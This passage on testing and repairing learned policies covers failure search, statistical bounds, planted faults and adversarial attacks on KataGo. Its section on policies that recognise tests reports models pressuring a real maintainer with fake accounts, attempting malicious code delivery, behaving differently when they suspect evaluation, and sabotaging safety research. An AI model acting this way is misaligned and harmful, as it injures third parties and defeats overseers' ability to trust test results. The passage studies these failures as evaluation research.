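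| Both | Signs say that both roads are closed | Runs out of power | Finds no route | No, if the claim is only that it arrives when it can |

In 2022, Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, in *Debugging a Policy*, made this comparison the basis of a definition. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be 1 if policy $\pi$ reaches the goal from situation $s$ and 0 if it does not, and let $V^*(s)$ be the best value that any policy could achieve. They call $s$ a bug in the policy if

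$$|V^\pi(s) - V^*(s)| > 0.$$

When both roads are closed, both values are 0, so the robot has no bug. When only the north road is closed, $V^*(s)$ is 1, so the failure was avoidable. Steinmetz and colleagues note that earlier searches for failures had checked only whether the policy failed.

The definition is hard to apply because the tester usually doesn't know $V^*(s)$. Finding it can be as hard as solving the planning problem, and people often train policies because planning is too slow. Testers therefore rely on checks that confirm some bugs and miss others. Steinmetz and colleagues showed that an optimistic estimate of the best possible result can't confirm a bug, and that the tester has to find a solution better than the policy's. For example, knowing that the shop is 4 km away in a straight line doesn't show that a usable road exists. An optimistic estimate can clear a policy, though,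 if even that estimate rules out success.

A person can provide the better solution. If the engineer steers the cup arm by joystick and gets the cup onto the tray, the task is possible. A planner can also provide it. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tool, AIProbe, that varies the surroundings and the task and uses a separate search program to look for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. The search program can use the same actions as the policy but does not rely on what the policy has learned. If the search succeeds where the policy fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the policy. If the search finds no safe solution, AIProbe attributes the failure to the surroundings, as when a pallet blocks every path through a warehouse. The second conclusion is less certain, because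 the search has limited depth and could miss a solution.

A planner may also have an unfair advantage. AIProbe's search program can try actions in the simulator, see where they lead, and go back. In the third row of the table, such a program would discover the barrier and then choose the south road from the start, but the robot cannot know about the barrier before it leaves. If roadworks block exactly one road each day, chosen at random and without a sign, no robot can arrive more than half the time, yet the planner would make every failure look avoidable. A fair comparison uses a planner or person with only the information that the policy had. The engineer should therefore steer the cup arm while looking only at its camera picture.

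Testers can sometimes manage without a better solution. Gross and colleagues use a method that Eniser and colleagues published in 2022, which compares the policy with itself on a harder and an easier version of a task. If the policy solves the hard version $s$ but fails on the easy version $t$, then

$$V^*(t) \ge V^*(s) \ge V^\pi(s) > V^\pi(t),$$

so some policy can do better on $t$, and the failure was avoidable. Gross and colleagues tested a policy that balances a pole on a cart and made its task easier by reducing the pole's initial tilt. They found more than 100 such bugs.

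The argument depends on $t$ being easier. If a pole leans right but is swinging left, a smaller tilt could make it harder to catch, and the tester would have introduced another false auxiliary assumption. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* describes a way to construct such comparisons automatically for planning problems. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) still calls designing checks that recognise bugs a major challenge.

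A policy's behaviour on an impossible task can still count against it. Mehta and colleagues describe a grid in which lava cuts off the goal. A policy that accounts for the lava will circle safely, while a policy that doesn't will walk into it. Missing the goal should not count against either policy, but walking into the lava should count against the second, because it was avoidable. Similarly, no policy could have picked up the object that researchers removed from the LIBERO scenes, but closing the gripper where the object used to be is still evidence of memorisation.

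### Assigning blame on synthetic websites

Impossible tasks can be common when a program generates the tests. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, had a language model create 500 websites with 6,842 tasks for training software agents. They searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task and found one for only 48.6% of them.

One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse cost $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. The "add to cart" button changed the page without putting anything in the cart, and no button could register an order. The site looked plausible, but no agent could have completed the purchase. After Zhang and colleagues used programs to find and repair such defects, 94.8% of tasks were possible.

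For each failed attempt, they assigned blame in a fixed order:

1. If no sequence of actions completes the task, the website is at fault.
2. If the site rejected a change to its records, or its records ended up inconsistent, the fault lies in the update.
3. If the agent's progress score was above 0.8 but it did not complete the task, the reward does not match the task.
4. Otherwise the policy is at fault, for example because it clicked the wrong element, missed a step or ran out of time.

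For agents trained on the unrepaired sites, faults of the first two kinds caused most failures. After the repairs these faults became rare, and the policy caused most of the remaining failures. If 51.4% of tasks are impossible, an agent that completes half of the possible ones fails 75.7% of the time, and impossible tasks account for about 68% of its failures. The agent trained on repaired sites completed 58.7% of its test tasks, so if 5.2% of them were impossible, those would account for about 13% of its failures.

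The search used to determine which tasks were possible had also guided the repairs, so it could have overstated the result. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote a second search program, which found that 92.9% of the tasks were possible after repair. They also replayed a sample by hand and found that 91.7% were possible.

The order of the questions favours the policy. An agent that clicks at random on an impossible task adds to the failures attributed to the website, although it would have failed on a working site too. A rejected update may also be the agent's fault, for instance if the agent submits an order before filling in the form. The environment's share therefore measures how many failures provide little evidence about the policy, and a better policy would not necessarily have avoided the remaining failures.

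### Is it too easy to refute a policy?

A failure of the cup arm counts against the engineer's claim, and against the policy, if it lies inside the claimed range of conditions, if others can repeat it often enough to contradict the claimed reliability, and if the arm could have avoided it. Someone selling the arm could object that every policy fails somewhere, so a tester who searches long enough will always find a failure and learn nothing from it. But the engineer did not claim that the arm never fails anywhere. A failure that meets all three conditions can be difficult to find, and finding one is informative because the engineer had said it would not occur.

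Whether a failure counts as avoidable depends on the standard. Steinmetz and colleagues also define a stricter standard, under which a policy has a bug wherever a more efficient solution exists. A robot that takes a route 10 metres longer than necessary fails by that standard, and a tester could find such failures in almost any learned policy. Steinmetz and colleagues suggest testing for what a policy must achieve, such as reaching the goal at all, even if its training also rewarded speed.

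If the engineer claimed success at every placement and the arm can't physically reach one of them, her claim is false, and the café owner should know. More training won't make the task possible, so the engineer should correct the claimed range.

People can disagree about whether a failure counts against a policy when it occurs under conditions that are possible but unlikely. Some argue that a failure hardly matters if users will almost never encounter it, and that engineers should spend their time on common failures. Others argue that a claim about every condition includes the unlikely ones, so engineers should either fix the policy or withdraw the claim.

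Rarity is hard to judge because a small share of the possible inputs can account for a much larger share of real driving. In the falsification competition, for example, very few of the permitted inputs break the speed limit, but a driver joining a motorway might deliberately choose one of them, with full throttle and no braking.

Estimates of how rare failures are can also be wrong. One requirement was that the car stay in second gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. In the version with stepped inputs, Part-X put the upper limit on the share of failing inputs at zero, yet it found a failing input in all ten runs. Random sampling found one after 74 simulations on average, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs fail.

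The number of users also matters. Suppose the arm always fails at a tray position that occurs once in 10,000 cups. In a café that serves 300 cups a day, this will happen about once a month, and the owner may not care if the cups are plastic. A company with arms in 1,000 such cafés will have about 30 failures a day, and some may involve hot coffee.

The engineer can't decide how much risk a café owner should accept, but she should find out why the arm failed before she calls the failure rare. If the arm misses a tray in an unusual corner because the joint reaches its limit there, the failure may occur only in that corner. But if the arm carries every cup to the tray's old spot, it will also miss when the tray is in ordinary positions.

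## What a search that finds no failure supports

Suppose the engineer's search uses up its simulations without finding a failure, and every cup is on a tray. The café owner asks what this result shows. The answer depends on how the program chose its trials. The simplest case is when it draws them at random.

### Three hundred clean trials

If the arm fails with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, it gets through all of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is about 4.9%, and higher failure rates make a clean record even less likely. After 300 clean trials, the engineer can therefore reject failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. For other numbers of trials, she solves

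$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% means that an arm with a failure rate above the bound has at most a 5% chance of showing no failures in the test. It is not the probability that this arm's failure rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the engineer believed before the test.

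The rule assumes that the trials are independent draws from the conditions the arm will meet in use, that the policy stays the same, that the scoring catches every failure, and that the engineer fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose she runs ten trials at each of 30 random placements, and the placement alone decides whether the arm succeeds. She then has only 30 independent results, so the bound is about 10% instead of 1%. If her scoring program misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

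The bound also applies only to the average failure rate. If the arm always fails at a tray position that comes up once in 1,000 trials, it still has a 74% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

None of this applies to a failure search, because the program picks each trial based on earlier results, so the trials are neither independent nor typical of use. It may spend 290 of 300 simulations around a single near miss and leave most of the table untested. But a good search can also reveal far more than random trials. By the rule of three, the competition's 15,000 random simulations without a speeding car put the share of failing inputs below 0.02%. That may well be right, yet two of the search programs found a failing input after only about 31 simulations on average.

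### Measuring a search with planted faults

An empty search supports the claim only to the extent that the search would probably have found a failure if there had been one. This is Mayo's condition for a severe test, applied to a search program. Let $d$ be the probability that the search finds a fault of a certain kind when the policy has one, and $q$ the engineer's belief, before the search, that it does. By Bayes' theorem, her belief after an empty search is

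$$\frac{q\,(1-d)}{q\,(1-d) + (1-q)}.$$

She can estimate $d$ by planting faults. For instance, she can insert a small program between the policy and the motors to spoil the movement whenever the tray is near the far left corner, or whenever the cup and tray are less than 12 cm apart. She can also train extra policies on flawed demonstrations. She builds 20 faulty arms with these methods and runs the same search on each, with the same number of simulations.

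If the search finds 14 of the 20 faults, her estimate of $d$ is 0.7. If it then finds nothing in the real policy, her belief that the policy has a fault falls from 0.5 to $0.15/0.65$, or about 0.23. Had the search found only two of the 20 faults, her belief would have fallen only to about 0.47.

Twenty faults give only a rough estimate of $d$. If the search finds 14 of them, $d$ could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and the final belief anywhere from 0.11 to 0.35. Even a search that finds all 20 might miss up to 14% of such faults, by the same calculation as for clean trials.

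Running the search again helps if it missed the six faults by chance. Two independent searches that find no failure would lower the engineer's belief that the arm has a fault to about 0.08. But the program may have missed the six faults because it never varies the lighting, in which case a second search that finds no failure adds no evidence. She can find out which explanation is right by repeating the search on the six arms whose faults it missed.

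### Do planted faults resemble natural ones?

The figure of 0.23 applies if the real policy's likely faults resemble the planted ones. Suppose ten of the 20 planted faults affected a large part of the table and the other ten affected small areas. The search found all ten of the large faults but only four of the small ones. If the real policy's likely faults are small, $d$ is 0.4 and her belief falls only to 0.375.

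Software engineers have for decades checked their tests by planting faults in the code, a practice known as mutation testing. A programmer changes the code, for example by turning a "less than" sign into a "greater than" sign, and checks that at least one test now fails. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, prefers the name "falsification test", because the changes are deliberate and "mutation" suggests something unpredictable. He considers the practice especially important when a single AI agent writes both the code and its tests. An engineer who both designs the search and plants the faults has a similar problem, since she will tend to plant the faults she designed the search to find. She can ask a colleague to plant them without telling her where they are.

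Programmers call a change that doesn't affect a program's results an equivalent mutant, and a fault planted in the cup arm can be equivalent in the same way. If the fault appears only when the ceiling lights are off, and the claim covers only tables with the lights on, the search should not report it. The engineer should therefore run each faulty arm in the condition where its fault should appear, and count only the faults that cause failures within the claimed range.

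Realism is harder to check. Barnes cites a recent analysis in which language models produced software faults that resembled real bugs more closely than faults from older, rule-based tools did. But a software bug is usually in a particular line, whereas a learned policy can have a fault that affects every movement, such as heading for the old spot. Flawed training is more likely than a program that spoils movements in one corner to produce this kind of fault.

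The engineer could also use natural faults by running the search on earlier versions of the arm that she knows are faulty. But she knows about those faults only because some test exposed them, so they are probably easier to find than the ones still hidden in the current version.

### A search that estimates what it has missed

Some search methods try to attach a guarantee to their own results. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, call the meaning of an empty search an important open question for the field. Search programs are fast because they sample unevenly, which makes it difficult to draw conclusions about the places they neglected. Part-X addresses this by dividing the range of inputs into regions and estimating the lowest robustness value in each. It starts with the whole range as one region and repeats these steps:

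1. It makes sure that it has enough simulations in the region to fit a surrogate, with prediction $\hat\mu(x)$ and uncertainty $\hat\sigma(x)$ for each input $x$.
2. It runs further simulations where the surrogate suggests that the value could be lowest.
3. It labels the region as safe if even a pessimistic estimate of its lowest value is positive:

$$\min_{x}\,\big[\hat\mu(x) - z\,\hat\sigma(x)\big] > 0,$$

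where $z$ sets the level of confidence. If even an optimistic estimate of the highest value is negative, it labels the region as failing. Otherwise it cuts the region into smaller ones and continues with each.

Part-X still runs some simulations in regions it has labelled, and removes a label if new results contradict it. At the end, it estimates the share of the whole range that fails.

The guarantee holds only if the same input always produces the same run, which is untrue of a policy that chooses its actions partly at random. The robustness value must also change smoothly, at least within small areas, and the surrogate must describe it well. If a fault occupies 1% of a region, forty random simulations would all miss it about 67% of the time, and a surrogate fitted to the other 99% may then predict high values everywhere. The share of the range is also not a failure rate in use, because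 people don't choose inputs evenly.

In the 2026 falsification competition, Khandait and colleagues had such guarantees to report only for Part-X. They published its 95% bounds but did not analyse them in depth. Random sampling provides a way to check the bounds, because if it takes 50 simulations on average to find a failing input, about one input in 50 fails. The table compares Part-X's bounds with the random-sampling estimates for four requirements, in the version of the competition with stepped inputs.

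| Requirement | Share of failing inputs, judging by random sampling | Part-X's 95% bounds |
|---|---|---|
| After shifting into fourth gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 seconds | About 2% | 0 to 7.7% |
| The engine stays below 4,750 revolutions per minute for 10 seconds | About 5% | 11.6% to 27.7% |
| If the engine stays below 3,000, speed stays below 50 for 8 seconds | About 0.2% | 3.4% to 19.7% |
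| The last two of five cars in a line keep regaining a gap of at least 8 metres | No failures in 15,000 simulations, so below 0.02% | 0 to 0 |

If 3.4% of inputs broke the third requirement, random sampling should have needed about 29 simulations to find a failure. It needed 472, about 16 times as many. The estimates from random sampling are rough, since each of the first three comes from ten runs, but they are very unlikely to be off by that much. If both methods sampled the same range evenly, Part-X's lower bounds are too high for two of these requirements.

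The last row is the most relevant to a search that finds no failure. Part-X used up to 2,000 simulations in each of ten runs, found no violation, and put the upper bound on the share of failing inputs at zero. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning, found violations in eight of its ten runs, after about 44 simulations on average, and the independent validator confirmed all eight. Under Part-X's smoothness assumption, inputs very close to a clear violation must also fail, so the true share can't be exactly zero. The share may be tiny, in which case the bound is nearly right, but it would still be a mistake to read the bound as evidence that no input fails.

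An engineer who uses such a method on the cup arm should also test its guarantee with planted faults. She can plant a fault that covers 2% of the range and check whether the bounds include 2%.

### Watching results as they arrive

The rule of three also fails if the engineer decides when to stop by looking at the results. Suppose she blames the equipment for each failure, restarts the count, and reports the first streak of 300 clean trials. An arm with a 1% failure rate has a 4.9% chance of completing a fixed set of 300 trials without a failure, but about a 65% chance of producing a streak that long within 2,000 trials.

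Fixing the number of trials in advance prevents this, but it wastes trials when the answer is clear early on. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give a rule that allows the tester to check after every trial. It compares a new robot policy with an old one. Each trial produces a score between 0 and 1 for each policy, $r_{1,n}$ for the new one and $r_{0,n}$ for the old. The tester keeps a running number that starts at $X_0 = 1$ and updates it by

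$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi_{n-1}\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big],$$

where $\xi_{n-1}$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on earlier results. She declares the new policy better as soon as $X_n$ reaches 20.

We can think of $X_n$ as the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the new policy. If that policy is no better, each bet is fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality her chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most one in 20. This limit holds whenever we stop the trials, so we can check the results as they come in. If $\xi$ is fixed at 0.5, a trial in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies her money by 1.5, and eight of these in a row turn her first dollar into about 25.6 dollars.

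Snyder and colleagues applied the method to more than 4,500 trials on real robots and 2,000 in simulation. It needed up to 70% fewer trials than methods with a fixed sample size. It also distinguished policies faster when the scores gave partial credit instead of only pass or fail. If the number never reaches 20, the tester has shown neither that the new policy is better nor that the two are equal.

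Their rule compares two policies, but the engineer can use the same idea to test a claim about one. To show that the arm fails in less than 1% of random trials, she can bet on a failure rate of 0.2%. She multiplies her number by $0.998/0.99$ after each success and by $0.002/0.01$, or 0.2, after each failure. It reaches 20 after 373 clean trials. Each failure means she needs about 200 more successes, but she doesn't have to start again. With the rule of three, she would have needed only about 300 trials, but that rule applies only if none of them fail.

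This rule for showing a low failure rate still needs random trials, but a rule for refuting a claim about every placement does not. If the arm succeeds at least 95% of the time at every placement, then it fails at most 5% of the time wherever the program tests next. The engineer can therefore let the program choose placements freely, multiplying her number by 4 after each failure and by about 0.84 after each success. If the claim is true, she has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Three failures in a row bring her number to 64, so she can reject the claim. No similar rule lets her count successes at chosen placements as support for the claim, because the program may not have tested the placements where the arm fails. Popper's asymmetry between refuting a general claim and supporting it therefore applies to this statistical claim too.

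### Policies that can recognise a test

All these methods assume that the policy behaves in a test as it would in use. A policy can violate this assumption without understanding anything about tests. Suppose the engineer marks every tray position with tape, in both training and testing, so that she can place the tray exactly. An arm that moves toward the tape will pass all her tests but miss the tray in a café, where there is no tape.

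She can solve that problem by removing the tape. Agents built on language models are harder to test, because they can often infer from the situation that they are being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) faced this difficulty after an incident in July 2026. In a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

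*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out whether this was an isolated case. Each scenario gave the model a security exercise with a permitted target and tested whether it attacked someone outside the exercise. The table shows how often each model got as far as trying to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main reason given in its written reasoning.

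| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
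| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither model attacked, but the two results support different conclusions. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, so its result is weak evidence of what it would do if an attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack was off limits. Even so, by the rule of three, seeing no attacks in 100 independent scenarios would only show with 95% confidence that the attack rate in such scenarios is below about 3%.

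Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they also wrote far more often that they might be in a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 did in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, meaning more reliably acting as intended. For example, a model that recognises 99% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves 20% of the time when it suspects nothing, has about a 55% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. Only about three of those tests would provide evidence of how it behaves in use.

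A test can also overstate how often a model would attack in reality, because a model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack thinking nobody will be hurt. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated, which makes its 32% attack rate hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because some models also write this in real use.

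They also had direct evidence that this belief doesn't fully explain Mythos 5's behavior. When they replayed the incident in a simulation, they added up to 16 pieces of information to its notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample. When asked separately, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person, so an evaluator who had only asked it questions would have recorded a pass.

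Other measurements from 2026 leave the size of the problem uncertain. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a substantive choice, in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The effect may be small in some models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test is distinct from acting on it, and cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness had little effect on what they did. That finding can't rule out an effect of unstated awareness.

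In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no case of it. But two of the models often refused the research tasks, so they had fewer chances to sabotage them. In a later round, UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did. This is a more severe test, because a model with a weak tendency to sabotage is more likely to reveal it when it doesn't have to take the first step. UK AISI still urges caution about the results, because models are increasingly aware of being tested and the tests covered a limited range of misbehaviour.

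Popper noticed that predictions in the human sciences can influence the events they predict. He called this the "Oedipus effect", after the legend in which an oracle's prophecy sets off the events that fulfil it. He suspected that a psychoanalyst's expectations could shape what patients said and so produce apparent confirmations of psychoanalytic theory. Signs that a language model is being tested can likewise produce the good behaviour its developer predicted. Unlike the prophecy, which came true, the developer's prediction may hold only during the test.

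The tester can measure how easily a model recognises her test as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that mixes records of tests with records of real use and measures how reliably a model distinguishes them. If the model can't tell them apart even when asked, the tester has better reason to think that a pass will carry over to real use. If it can, she could make the test more realistic and run it again, or check a sample of the model's work in real use, since a model can't adjust its behaviour to a check it doesn't detect.

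## Repairing a refuted policy and testing it again

Suppose the cup arm misses the tray wherever the engineer moves it, and she has checked the camera, the arm's reach and her other assumptions. She accepts that her claim is false and has four choices. She can retrain the arm on the cases where it failed. She can change its design, for example by adding a program that finds the tray in the camera picture and passes its position to the policy. She can leave the arm as it is and claim less for it, or she can abandon the arm. Each of the first three choices gives her a new claim, and the café owner has to decide whether to trust it more than the last one.

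### Repairs that only absorb the known failure

Popper's rule that a repair must not make a theory harder to test excludes what philosophers call ad hoc rescues. In his 1957 essay, Popper gave Marx's theory of history as an example. He thought its early predictions were testable and had turned out false, and that Marx's followers then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. This saved the theory, but afterwards no event could count against it.

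Lakatos wanted repairs to add empirical content. He judged theories in series, each one a repaired version of the last. A series is progressive if the repairs predict new facts and some of these predictions come true. It is degenerating if the repairs only explain facts that were already known.

When Uranus and Mercury strayed from the orbits that Newton's theory implied, Urbain Le Verrier proposed in each case that an unknown planet was pulling on them. For Uranus, he calculated where to look, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that place. For Mercury, he proposed a planet called Vulcan, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without it. Astronomers could test both repairs, so neither was ad hoc in Popper's sense.

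The engineer can judge a retrained arm in the same way. Suppose she records 50 demonstrations with the tray in each of four new positions, and the retrained arm then succeeds nearly every time in all four. It may have learned to look for the tray, or it may have memorised five positions and go to whichever one best matches the picture. Only the first explanation predicts success at a sixth position. The repair should count only if the retrained arm also survives a new search for failures of the same kind.

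She has to define "the same kind" of failure before she searches. Counting only the tray in those four positions is too narrow, because the retrained arm will pass automatically. Counting any failure at all is too broad, because she would then reject a repair that had nothing to do with the grip over one slippery cup. She can use the rival explanation to set a sensible boundary and include every placement within the claimed range where an arm that relies on memorised positions should miss.

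A fair test of the repair could then go like this:

1. She stops training, so that the arm stays the same throughout the test.
2. She fixes the number of trials and the rule for rejecting the repair.
3. She runs the search on the old arm, to confirm that it finds this kind of fault.
4. She runs the same search on the retrained arm, starting from scratch instead of from the recorded failures.
5. She repeats some trials with the tray in its original spot, because retraining can damage what the arm could already do.

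### Why old failures can't clear the repaired policy

The engineer still needs a new search, because the four failures that refuted the old arm are now training data. If she only reran them, an arm that memorised five positions would pass as easily as one that finds the tray. She will learn more from a single trial at a new position.

Retesting the old failures is still useful, but only for showing that a repair didn't work. If the retrained arm misses at a position where she gave it 50 demonstrations, the repair hasn't fixed even the failure she knew about.

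She could hold some of the failures back from training and test the new arm on those. That is better, but the old search found them by targeting the old arm's weaknesses. The new arm may have other weaknesses, as one of Uesato and colleagues' humanoids did.

Failures held back from training also stop being an independent test if an engineer uses them to choose between repairs. If she tries ten repairs and keeps the first that passes, that repair may have passed by luck, even though she never trained on those failures.

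### KataGo and the cyclic attack

Researchers have tested repairs unusually thoroughly in the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every free point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. It searches ahead before each move, and with 64 or more "visits" (the unit of search) per move, it plays better than any human.

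In 2023 Wang and colleagues showed that a weak opponent could beat KataGo. They trained the opponent by reinforcement learning against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's response to any position, but its training did not use KataGo's weights. It learned to let KataGo surround a small group of its stones, so that KataGo's stones formed a ring. It then surrounded the ring from outside and captured it, while KataGo misjudged the danger.

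This opponent won 97% of games against a 2022 version of KataGo that used 4,096 visits per move. It also loses to human amateurs, so its general strength doesn't explain the wins. People can learn the cyclic attack, and they can easily teach a novice to defend against it. KataGo would have kept an almost perfect record against ordinary opponents, who rarely build the rings of stones that the attack relies on.

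KataGo's developer began repairing the program in December 2022. It kept playing against itself, but 0.08% of the games now started from hand-written positions based on the attack. He added other versions of the ring as players found them, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. The repaired program defended well against the original opponent, so anyone who tested it only on the known failure would have concluded that the problem was solved.

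Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, ran the fresh search by further training opponents from the earlier attacks against frozen copies of the repaired versions. They also tried two defences of their own. The table gives the win rate of an opponent trained against each version.

| Version under attack | Defence | Opponent wins | Visits per move by the defender |
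|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on cyclic positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such training | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 56% | 65,536 |
| Separate version of KataGo | Nine rounds of training against new opponents | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program | A different type of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

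All six opponents used a cyclic attack. The drop from 65% to 56% doesn't show that the program improved between December 2023 and May 2024, because the opponents were different and the later version had 16 times as much search, which generally helps the defender.

Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in the December 2023 version. They trained an opponent from an earlier starting point to encourage it to explore, and it won 91% of games at 512 visits without using a ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a board position stopped KataGo from recapturing. This "gift attack" worked less well when KataGo searched more. Because it is a different kind of failure, it does not count against the repair of the cyclic weakness, but it does count against the broader claim that KataGo beats any opponent that an amateur can beat.

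### Nine rounds of repair

A defender that trains against one attack may learn to resist only that attack, so Tseng and colleagues repeated the cycle. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest opponent, then trained the opponent against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the opponents it had trained against, losing only a low single-digit percentage of games. The opponent from the last round, which KataGo had not trained against, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

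That opponent had trained against every earlier version of the defence. As a more independent check, Tseng and colleagues trained another opponent, starting from an early stage of the original attack and playing against only the final version of KataGo. It also found a ring attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, and its training took less than 5% of the computation used to train KataGo. To a human player, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to counter.

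At 4,096 visits, however, this independent opponent won only 4% of games. A tester who relied on it alone might have concluded that the repair nearly worked for a KataGo with plenty of search, but the results from the opponent with nine rounds of experience show that it did not. An independent search avoids testing the policy on its own training data but may be too weak to find the remaining flaws, so it makes sense to run both kinds of search.

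Tseng and colleagues also changed the design. KataGo's developer had suggested that the fault lay in its convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches and may therefore evaluate large rings badly. If so, a network that relates distant points directly should do better. They built a program around one such network, a vision transformer, and it won two of three games against professionals. It lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an opponent trained against it, and 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original opponent, which had not trained against it. The redesign did not repair the fault, but it tested the developer's explanation well, and the result counts heavily against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never have to evaluate a ring correctly.

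The retraining looks mostly degenerating by Lakatos's standard. Each repair dealt with the attacks already known, and the prediction that it would also stop the next ring failed. Someone defending KataGo could object that the standard is impossible to meet, since an attacker with enough computing power will eventually beat any program. The engineer can answer this by limiting the attacker's computation in advance, claiming, for instance, that no opponent trained with less than a tenth of KataGo's own computation wins more than 5% of games. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly in this way, and by this measure the defences helped, because they generally increased the computation an attack required. The newest KataGo they tested dates from May 2024, and later versions may resist better. Tseng and colleagues thought a full defence might be possible with a much larger and more varied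 collection of attacks, but in their nine rounds, producing the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

### Training ships on their own failures

KataGo's developer added failures to the training by hand, but a search program can supply them continuously. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, did this for a simulated ship that must reach a goal on the open sea while obeying the international rules for avoiding collisions. They studied three types of encounter in which the ship must give way: crossing, head-on and overtaking. Once such an encounter has lasted a minute, the ship must turn by at least 20 degrees within 75 seconds and remove the risk of collision within 150 seconds.

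In each round of training, the program draws 16 starting situations. For each one, it makes at most 320 attempts to find movements of the other ship that cause the policy to break the rule. The other ship must obey its own rules, so that its violations can't be the reason the policy fails. Because the rule has the form "if there is an encounter, then give way", a ship that meets no other ship trivially counts as satisfying it. The search therefore first steers the ships into an encounter and only then looks for a violation.

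The resulting scenarios go into a pool of up to 1,024, and the policy trains on them. When the pool is full, each new scenario replaces the oldest, so the policy trains mainly on the weaknesses of its recent versions.

Müller and colleagues trained policies with three search methods and compared them with a baseline trained on random scenarios. They ran each method ten times and tested all the policies on 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 from the training pools.

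| | Trained on random scenarios | Trained on counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| **Random test scenarios** | | |
| Obeys the rule when there is an encounter | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% |
| Scenarios with an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% |
| Breaks the rule, as a share of all scenarios | 4.3% | 3.4–3.7% |
| Reaches the goal | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% |
| **Scenarios from the training pools** | | |
| Obeys the rule when there is an encounter | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |

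Training on counterexamples made the ship much more likely to give way. On random scenarios, however, it reached its goal less than half the time, compared with three quarters for the baseline, and earned less total reward. It also made wider evasive turns and got into more encounters. Because of the extra encounters, the share of all random scenarios in which it broke the rule fell by less than one percentage point. The repair clearly improves conduct in encounters, but a shipowner who needs the cargo to arrive would not accept it as it stands. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the new method, because Müller and colleagues tuned the training settings for the baseline and used the same settings for the other policies.

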